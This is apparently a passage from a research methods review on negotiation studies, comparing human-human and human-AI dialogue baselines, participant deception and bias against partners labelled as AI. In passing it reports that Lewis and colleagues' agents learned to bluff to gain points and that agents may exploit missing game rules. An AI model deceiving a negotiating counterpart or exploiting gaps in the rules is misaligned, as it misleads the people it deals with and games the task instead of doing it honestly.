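An agent's failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people fail at the same task. In the negotiations that Lewis and colleagues collected, pairs of people reached no deal 19.9% of the time. Their simplest agent reached no deal in 23.5% of its negotiations with people, which is less than four percentage points worse. The comparison is rough because the agent played only the scenarios held back from training.

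*PieArena* uses its human sessions as "calibration anchors" for comparing models with people. Its 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the largest possible joint gain in a job negotiation. The standard deviation across pairs was 8.5 percentage points, so the true average for such students is probably between about 84% and 91%. Comparing models with this average shows which did better than trained people and which did worse. The calculated maximum couldn't show this, because players with hidden priorities may have no reliable way of reaching it.

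Human records also help researchers see when people and AI agents get similar results through different behaviour. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in multi-player bargaining games under identical conditions. People and language models earned similar totals within their own groups but traded in different ways. The Bayesian agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that other players often rejected.

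The human average may be too low a standard. In Lewis and colleagues' corpus, nearly a quarter of the agreed deals were inefficient, so an agent could beat those players and still miss good trades. It makes sense to report the agent's share of the maximum next to the human figure.

### Faults in the task

If two people can't finish a game, or finish it without discussing anything but numbers, the game is probably at fault. If one player is an agent, the problem could also come from the agent. In *The Negochat Corpus of Human-agent Negotiation Dialogues*, Konovalov, Artstein and colleagues (2016) had 105 people negotiate a job offer with a program, and 36 of the negotiations ended without agreement. The cause could be the program's demands, the rules, the 30-minute limit or the participants. Having a few dozen pairs of people play the same game would have narrowed down the cause.

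The argument for collecting human-human dialogues first is an inference from practice. Chawla and colleagues designed the camping game after finding faults in two earlier human corpora. One was full of bare offers, and the other had many side deals that were hard to score. They could see both faults in the transcripts without testing an agent. But they give these faults as a reason for designing a new game, and the conclusion that every project should start with human-human dialogues goes further than that.

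Human pairs won't reveal every fault either. People fill gaps in the instructions with common sense, and two players who find a form confusing can ask each other what it means. An agent may take advantage of a missing rule, or add to its final answer an explanation that the software can't read, as Claude models did in *PieArena*. It also helps to test the game with a few agents before finalizing the rules.

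### Two people in every dialogue

A human-human dialogue shows two people bargaining instead of the one in a human-AI dialogue, so the 1,030 camping dialogues contain 2,060 examples of a person negotiating. Chawla and colleagues made their task symmetric partly for this reason, and Lewis and colleagues trained their network on both sides of each dialogue.

The saving is smaller than it looks because researchers pay each participant. At the camping study's rate of about $3.67 a player, $1,000 pays for roughly 270 human performances whether the partners are people or programs, although programs add running costs. The two sides of a conversation also influence each other, so 2,060 performances carry less information than 2,060 independent ones would.

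Human-human dialogues record how people respond to other people's arguments. In a human-AI dialogue, the agent writes half of the conversation. If it never mentions a sick relative or complains that an offer is unfair, researchers can't learn how people would respond to such arguments.

### Training data after language models

In 2017, researchers had to collect human-human dialogues before they could test an agent that wrote its own messages, because the network learned both English and how to bargain from the transcripts. That reason mostly no longer applies, because general-purpose models can negotiate from written instructions. A team with a payoff sheet and access to a model can now build a working agent the same day.

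Human dialogues remain useful for narrower kinds of training. The Diplomacy study by Li and colleagues used human messages to bring the models' mix of tactics closer to human players'. A team that wants a realistic artificial partner still needs human dialogues to build it and a separate set to check it.

The main objection to training on human dialogues is that an agent will pick up people's bad habits, which is why Chawla and colleagues showed their participants a training video. But leaving out human data would not guarantee an honest agent. The agents that Lewis and colleagues built learned to bluff by pursuing points, although the people in their data were generally honest.

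The objection is also weak when the dialogues serve only as a baseline, because a researcher who wants to know how well people bargain needs a record that includes their mistakes.

### Data that outlast one agent

The NegoChat corpus, which Mannekote and colleagues later had GPT-3 reword, shows how much a single program can shape a set of dialogues. Konovalov and colleagues collected it by the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person does part of a system's work. Here the hidden person only translated, for example turning "I offer you a salary of 20,000" into Offer(Salary=20,000), while a program called NCAgent made the candidate's decisions. The participants were therefore negotiating with an AI agent, and they knew it.

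NCAgent made 1,704 offers and asked only 34 questions, while the employers made 1,292 offers and asked 79. Konovalov and colleagues point out that these counts depend on the strategy they had set for the agent, so people might well have behaved differently with a program that asked more questions. The formal language also could not express a conditional offer, such as a company car in return for either longer hours or a smaller pension. The agent therefore never received such an offer as a single trade, although multi-issue games are meant to test such trades. These limits matter little for the corpus's intended use, which was to train software to recognise what people mean.

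Later reuse of KODIS, a corpus of disputes over a jersey, is some evidence that human-human dialogues stay useful longer than human-AI ones. The corpus includes 749 dialogues with GPT-4 that Hale and colleagues collected between November 2023 and June 2024. When Kwon and colleagues compared people with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models in 2025, they left out the GPT-4 dialogues and used 248 between people. They did the same in their 2026 study of personality. They needed a human baseline, so leaving out the GPT-4 dialogues wasn't a criticism of them. But the human dialogues served as a standard for models that didn't exist when Hale and colleagues collected them, while the GPT-4 dialogues mainly record how people interacted with that model.

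Human-human dialogues can also become outdated, though probably more slowly than dialogues with a particular model. People who have used chatbots for years may write or bargain differently from the camping participants, and some may ask a chatbot for help during the negotiation.

More seriously, human-human data can't show how a deployed agent affects its user. Nobody in the camping dialogues had to explain their wishes to an agent or decide whether to trust the deal it made. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the weaker model got worse prices for its users, and researchers couldn't have found this by recording two people bargaining for themselves.

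### How people treat a partner they believe is a machine

People don't treat machines and other people entirely alike, which makes a human baseline harder to use. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, gathered 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. People were less generous and less morally engaged with artificial partners, and saw them as less competent and less likeable. Trust and task performance were generally comparable. The researchers searched the literature in February 2024, so the review contains little evidence about how people react to recent language models.

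The clearest evidence on bargaining comes from an experiment in which every player was human but some were labelled "AI". In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal, with or without the third. Players made offers by choosing squares on a grid and couldn't chat. Each saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI" but didn't know their own label. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of ability, so any difference between players with different labels came from how others treated them.

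In groups with both labels, the "AI" players earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by the "Human" players. They took part in slightly fewer deals (83.5% compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. When "Human" players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the "Human" opponent and 2.4 to the "AI" one. The gap in earnings showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

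These figures may overstate the label's effect in a two-party negotiation, where there is nobody else to favour. When all three players had the same label, average earnings were much closer, at £0.805 for all-"Human" groups and £0.768 for all-"AI" groups. Conversation could also weaken or strengthen the effect, depending on whether the agent comes across as friendly or odd.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) had participants bargain over how to divide 100 points with either another person or a real agent based on GPT. One side made an offer, the other could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first side could refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal multiplied the first player's eventual points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4, so an even split was worth 50 points each at the first offer but 30 and 20 at the second.

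People offered more to human partners than to the agent, but they were about equally willing to accept unfair offers from either. In a third version of the game, the agent's earnings could benefit another participant. This made people more willing to accept its unfair offers, but didn't make their own offers to it significantly more generous.

Earlier results are mixed on whether people bargain differently with AI than with humans. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents, although they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. Fu and colleagues review an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than similar offers from humans. They also describe a study by Chen and Huang (2026)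 in which people playing retailers negotiated with language models playing suppliers. The outcomes mostly resembled established results from human pairs, but the models obtained higher wholesale prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and could only exchange structured offers.

On balance, there is reasonable evidence that people make less generous offers to machines than to other people, but much less agreement about how they respond to a machine's offers. A human-human baseline could therefore make an agent seem worse at bargaining than it is. If an agent bargains exactly as well as the person it represents, but the other side makes it lower offers because it is an AI, the person will do worse with the agent than without it.

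Saying that an AI acts for a person may not close this gap in earnings. Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the "AI" players were independent agents and others that they were acting on a person's behalf. The gap was £0.160 a round with the independent agents and £0.148 with those acting for a person. The experiment gave little sign that mentioning a human client helps, though it could not rule out a small benefit.

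### What to tell participants

Human-human and human-AI sessions can differ in whether the partner is a human or an AI, and in which of the two the participant thinks it is. The table sorts the studies by both.

| | Partner was a person | Partner was a program |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants were led to think it was a person** | The camping dialogues and the corpus of books, hats and balls | The agent tests by Lewis and colleagues, and the GPT-4 disputes in KODIS |
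| **Participants were told it was a program** | The "AI" players of Godazgar and colleagues | NegoChat, the student sessions in *PieArena*, and the AI sessions of Fu and colleagues |

The human-human camping dialogues differ from an openly labelled AI session in both the negotiating partner and what people know about that partner. If people get worse deals in the AI session, the agent may have bargained harder, or the people may have behaved differently because they knew they were talking to an AI.

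Lewis and colleagues avoided this problem by telling everyone that their partner was human. Participants all believed the same thing, so differences in the results reflected what the agents did. This advantage, however, depended on a false statement. People can't give informed consent to talk to a machine if the researcher tells them it's a person. Participants who later learn the truth may also disbelieve researchers who really have paired them with a person. And the results don't show how people would treat an agent that identifies itself as a machine.

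Other researchers have used milder or better documented forms of deception. Hale and colleagues left the partner's nature ambiguous but implied that it was human, and told participants the truth at the end. They also asked whether people thought they had been talking to a person or an AI, which lets later researchers examine belief separately. Godazgar and colleagues instead led people to believe that players were AI when they were not, with approval from an ethics board and a full explanation afterwards. Of the 2,227 participants who answered a question about this belief, 9.2% said they had doubted that the players were AI.

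Researchers can also keep the information equal without deceiving anyone by telling everyone that their partner may be another participant or an AI system, and that they will find out which afterwards. Both groups then start with the same expectation, but human pairs may become suspicious of each other and talk less naturally.

If participants guess at the end whether their partner was a human or an AI, the researcher should keep those who guessed "AI" in the main analysis. Participants will recognize an agent that repeats itself or makes strange offers, so dropping those who noticed would leave only the agent's most convincing conversations and make it look better than it was.

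If a study makes claims about an agent in use, its participants should know what people negotiating with that agent in practice would know. *PieArena*'s invitation told students they would negotiate with a conversational AI and offered a written exercise as an alternative. The study still collected well over a hundred human-AI sessions, though students also earned course credit for taking part, which an online study can't offer.

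### PieArena's sessions with students

The students in *PieArena* came from negotiation courses at an American business school. Some negotiated with each other and some with GPT-5, a 2025 model. In some sessions, GPT-5 had extra prompts that made it track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

| | Job offer | Property sale | Hiring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Another student | GPT-5, half with the extra prompts | GPT-5 with the extra prompts |
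| Issues | Several | Price only | Several |
| Special preparation | None reported | None reported | Coaching on multi-issue bargaining |
| Negotiations analysed | 23 | 68 | 40 |
| Result | 87.4% of the possible joint gain | Students took 39.7% of the gains | Students took 53.8% of the gains |

GPT-5 clearly did better than the students in the property sale. The two sides had $200,000 to divide, and the students got about $79,000 on average. The 95% confidence interval for their share was 35.5% to 44.2%, well below half.

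However, the students were always the sellers. *PieArena*'s games between models show that one role can have a built-in advantage, and the paper reports no sessions in which students sold the property to other students. If student sellers normally get 40% from student buyers, GPT-5 bargained no better than the average student, but if they normally get half, it bargained much better. A human-human baseline would show how much student sellers normally get.

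In the hiring case, the researchers randomly assigned the roles, so 50% is a more natural standard. The students' 53.8% was not significantly different from it (p = 0.40). With only 40 negotiations, the confidence interval ran from 44.5% to 62.9%, which is consistent with either a modest loss or a substantial win. The researchers conclude only that they found no evidence of a medium or larger difference.

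The three results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that students cooperate well with each other, lose to AI on price and hold their own on several issues. The students never played the same scenario with both a human and an AI partner, and the coaching and GPT-5's prompts also changed. The human pairs' 87.4% also measures something different, how much the two sides gained together, while the other two percentages describe how the two sides divided their gains.

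The shares also exclude the seven of 89 property sessions and four of 55 hiring sessions that ended without a deal. The students' incentives included a $200 lottery for completed deals, which may have encouraged some to settle for a poor price.

The researchers could have isolated the effect of the partner by randomly assigning students to sell the property to either a classmate or GPT-5, with the same instructions and incentives.

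### Choosing the order of work

The right order depends mainly on the claim that the researcher wants to make.

| Order | When it is right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human-human first | The task is new, or the dialogues will serve as a standard for several agents | Later sessions may differ in date and participants as well as partner |
| Both at once, with random assignment | The claim is that people do better or worse with an AI than with a person | It needs more participants at once, and an untested task can spoil both sets |
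| Human-AI first | The question is about one agent, or about a choice between two | The researcher can't easily tell faults in the agent from faults in the task |

Collecting human-human dialogues first makes most sense for a new game, because researchers can correct the rules before paying for a large study. It also suits groups that expect to test several models, since each model would otherwise need its own baseline. The first stage can be small if its only purpose is to find faults in the game.

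Comparing the human-human dialogues from the first stage with agent sessions held much later is a problem because the date and the participant pool change along with the partner. The camping participants came from Mechanical Turk and talked to each other during the pandemic. A team testing an agent today would recruit from another site, such as Prolific, and many of its participants would have used chatbots for years.

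Suppose that human pairs in an old corpus averaged 37 joint points, new human pairs recruited alongside the agent sessions average 38.5, and today's participants average 39 with an agent. Of the 2-point difference between the old pairs and the agent sessions, 1.5 points came from the change in participants or circumstances and only 0.5 from the agent. The old corpus alone could not have shown this, however large it was. A researcher who already has an older corpus should therefore collect some new human-human dialogues with the human-AI ones and compare the agent mainly with the new human pairs.

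Even when human-human and human-AI dialogues are collected at the same time, a fair comparison needs random assignment, as KODIS shows. Hale and colleagues put participants in a virtual waiting room and gave them GPT-4 only if no human partner turned up within seven minutes. This kept people from waiting in vain, but it made the two groups different from the start. By the published counts, about 27% of participants from Mexico and 22% of those from the United States got GPT-4, compared with 10% from the United Kingdom and 4% from Canada. Everyone in the GPT-4 group had also waited seven minutes, which could matter in a study of anger.

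The buyer also always wrote first in human pairs, whereas GPT-4 always wrote first in its conversations, whichever role it had. If people were calmer with GPT-4, a researcher couldn't tell whether the cause was the model, the wait, the country or the opening message. The dialogues are still useful for studying how people responded to GPT-4 in a heated dispute, and Hale and colleagues collected them as a supplement to a corpus mainly about human conflict.

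A small change to the waiting room would fix most of this. The software could wait until two participants had arrived, then randomly either connect them to each other or pair each with an AI agent. Both groups would then have waited for the same reason and arrived at the same times. With 400 participants and a 50% chance of each option, this would produce about 100 human-human and 200 human-AI dialogues. The researcher would also need to use the same speaking order in both groups and record who drops out of each, because people who dislike talking to an AI may leave early. Godazgar and colleagues analysed 2,234 of the 3,249 people who joined a group, but their combined figures don't show whether the labels affected who left.

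Randomly assigning people to a human or an AI partner is worth the trouble for any claim about the difference an AI partner makes, but many practical questions don't require it. For example, a company choosing between two agents can randomly assign customers to one or the other and compare the results. Human pairs would add context but wouldn't change which agent did better.

Starting with human-agent dialogues was also reasonable for NegoChat. Konovalov and colleagues wanted software that could understand what people write to a negotiating program. People may write differently to each other, so dialogues between human pairs would have been a less direct source. Collecting the NegoChat dialogues cost a little under $250, including fees and web hosting, and labeling them added about $200.

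The same reasoning applies when an agent is already in use and may be harming people. If customers are agreeing to terms they don't understand, the company should study those conversations at once. It can collect a human baseline later if it needs to know whether human sales staff cause the same problem.
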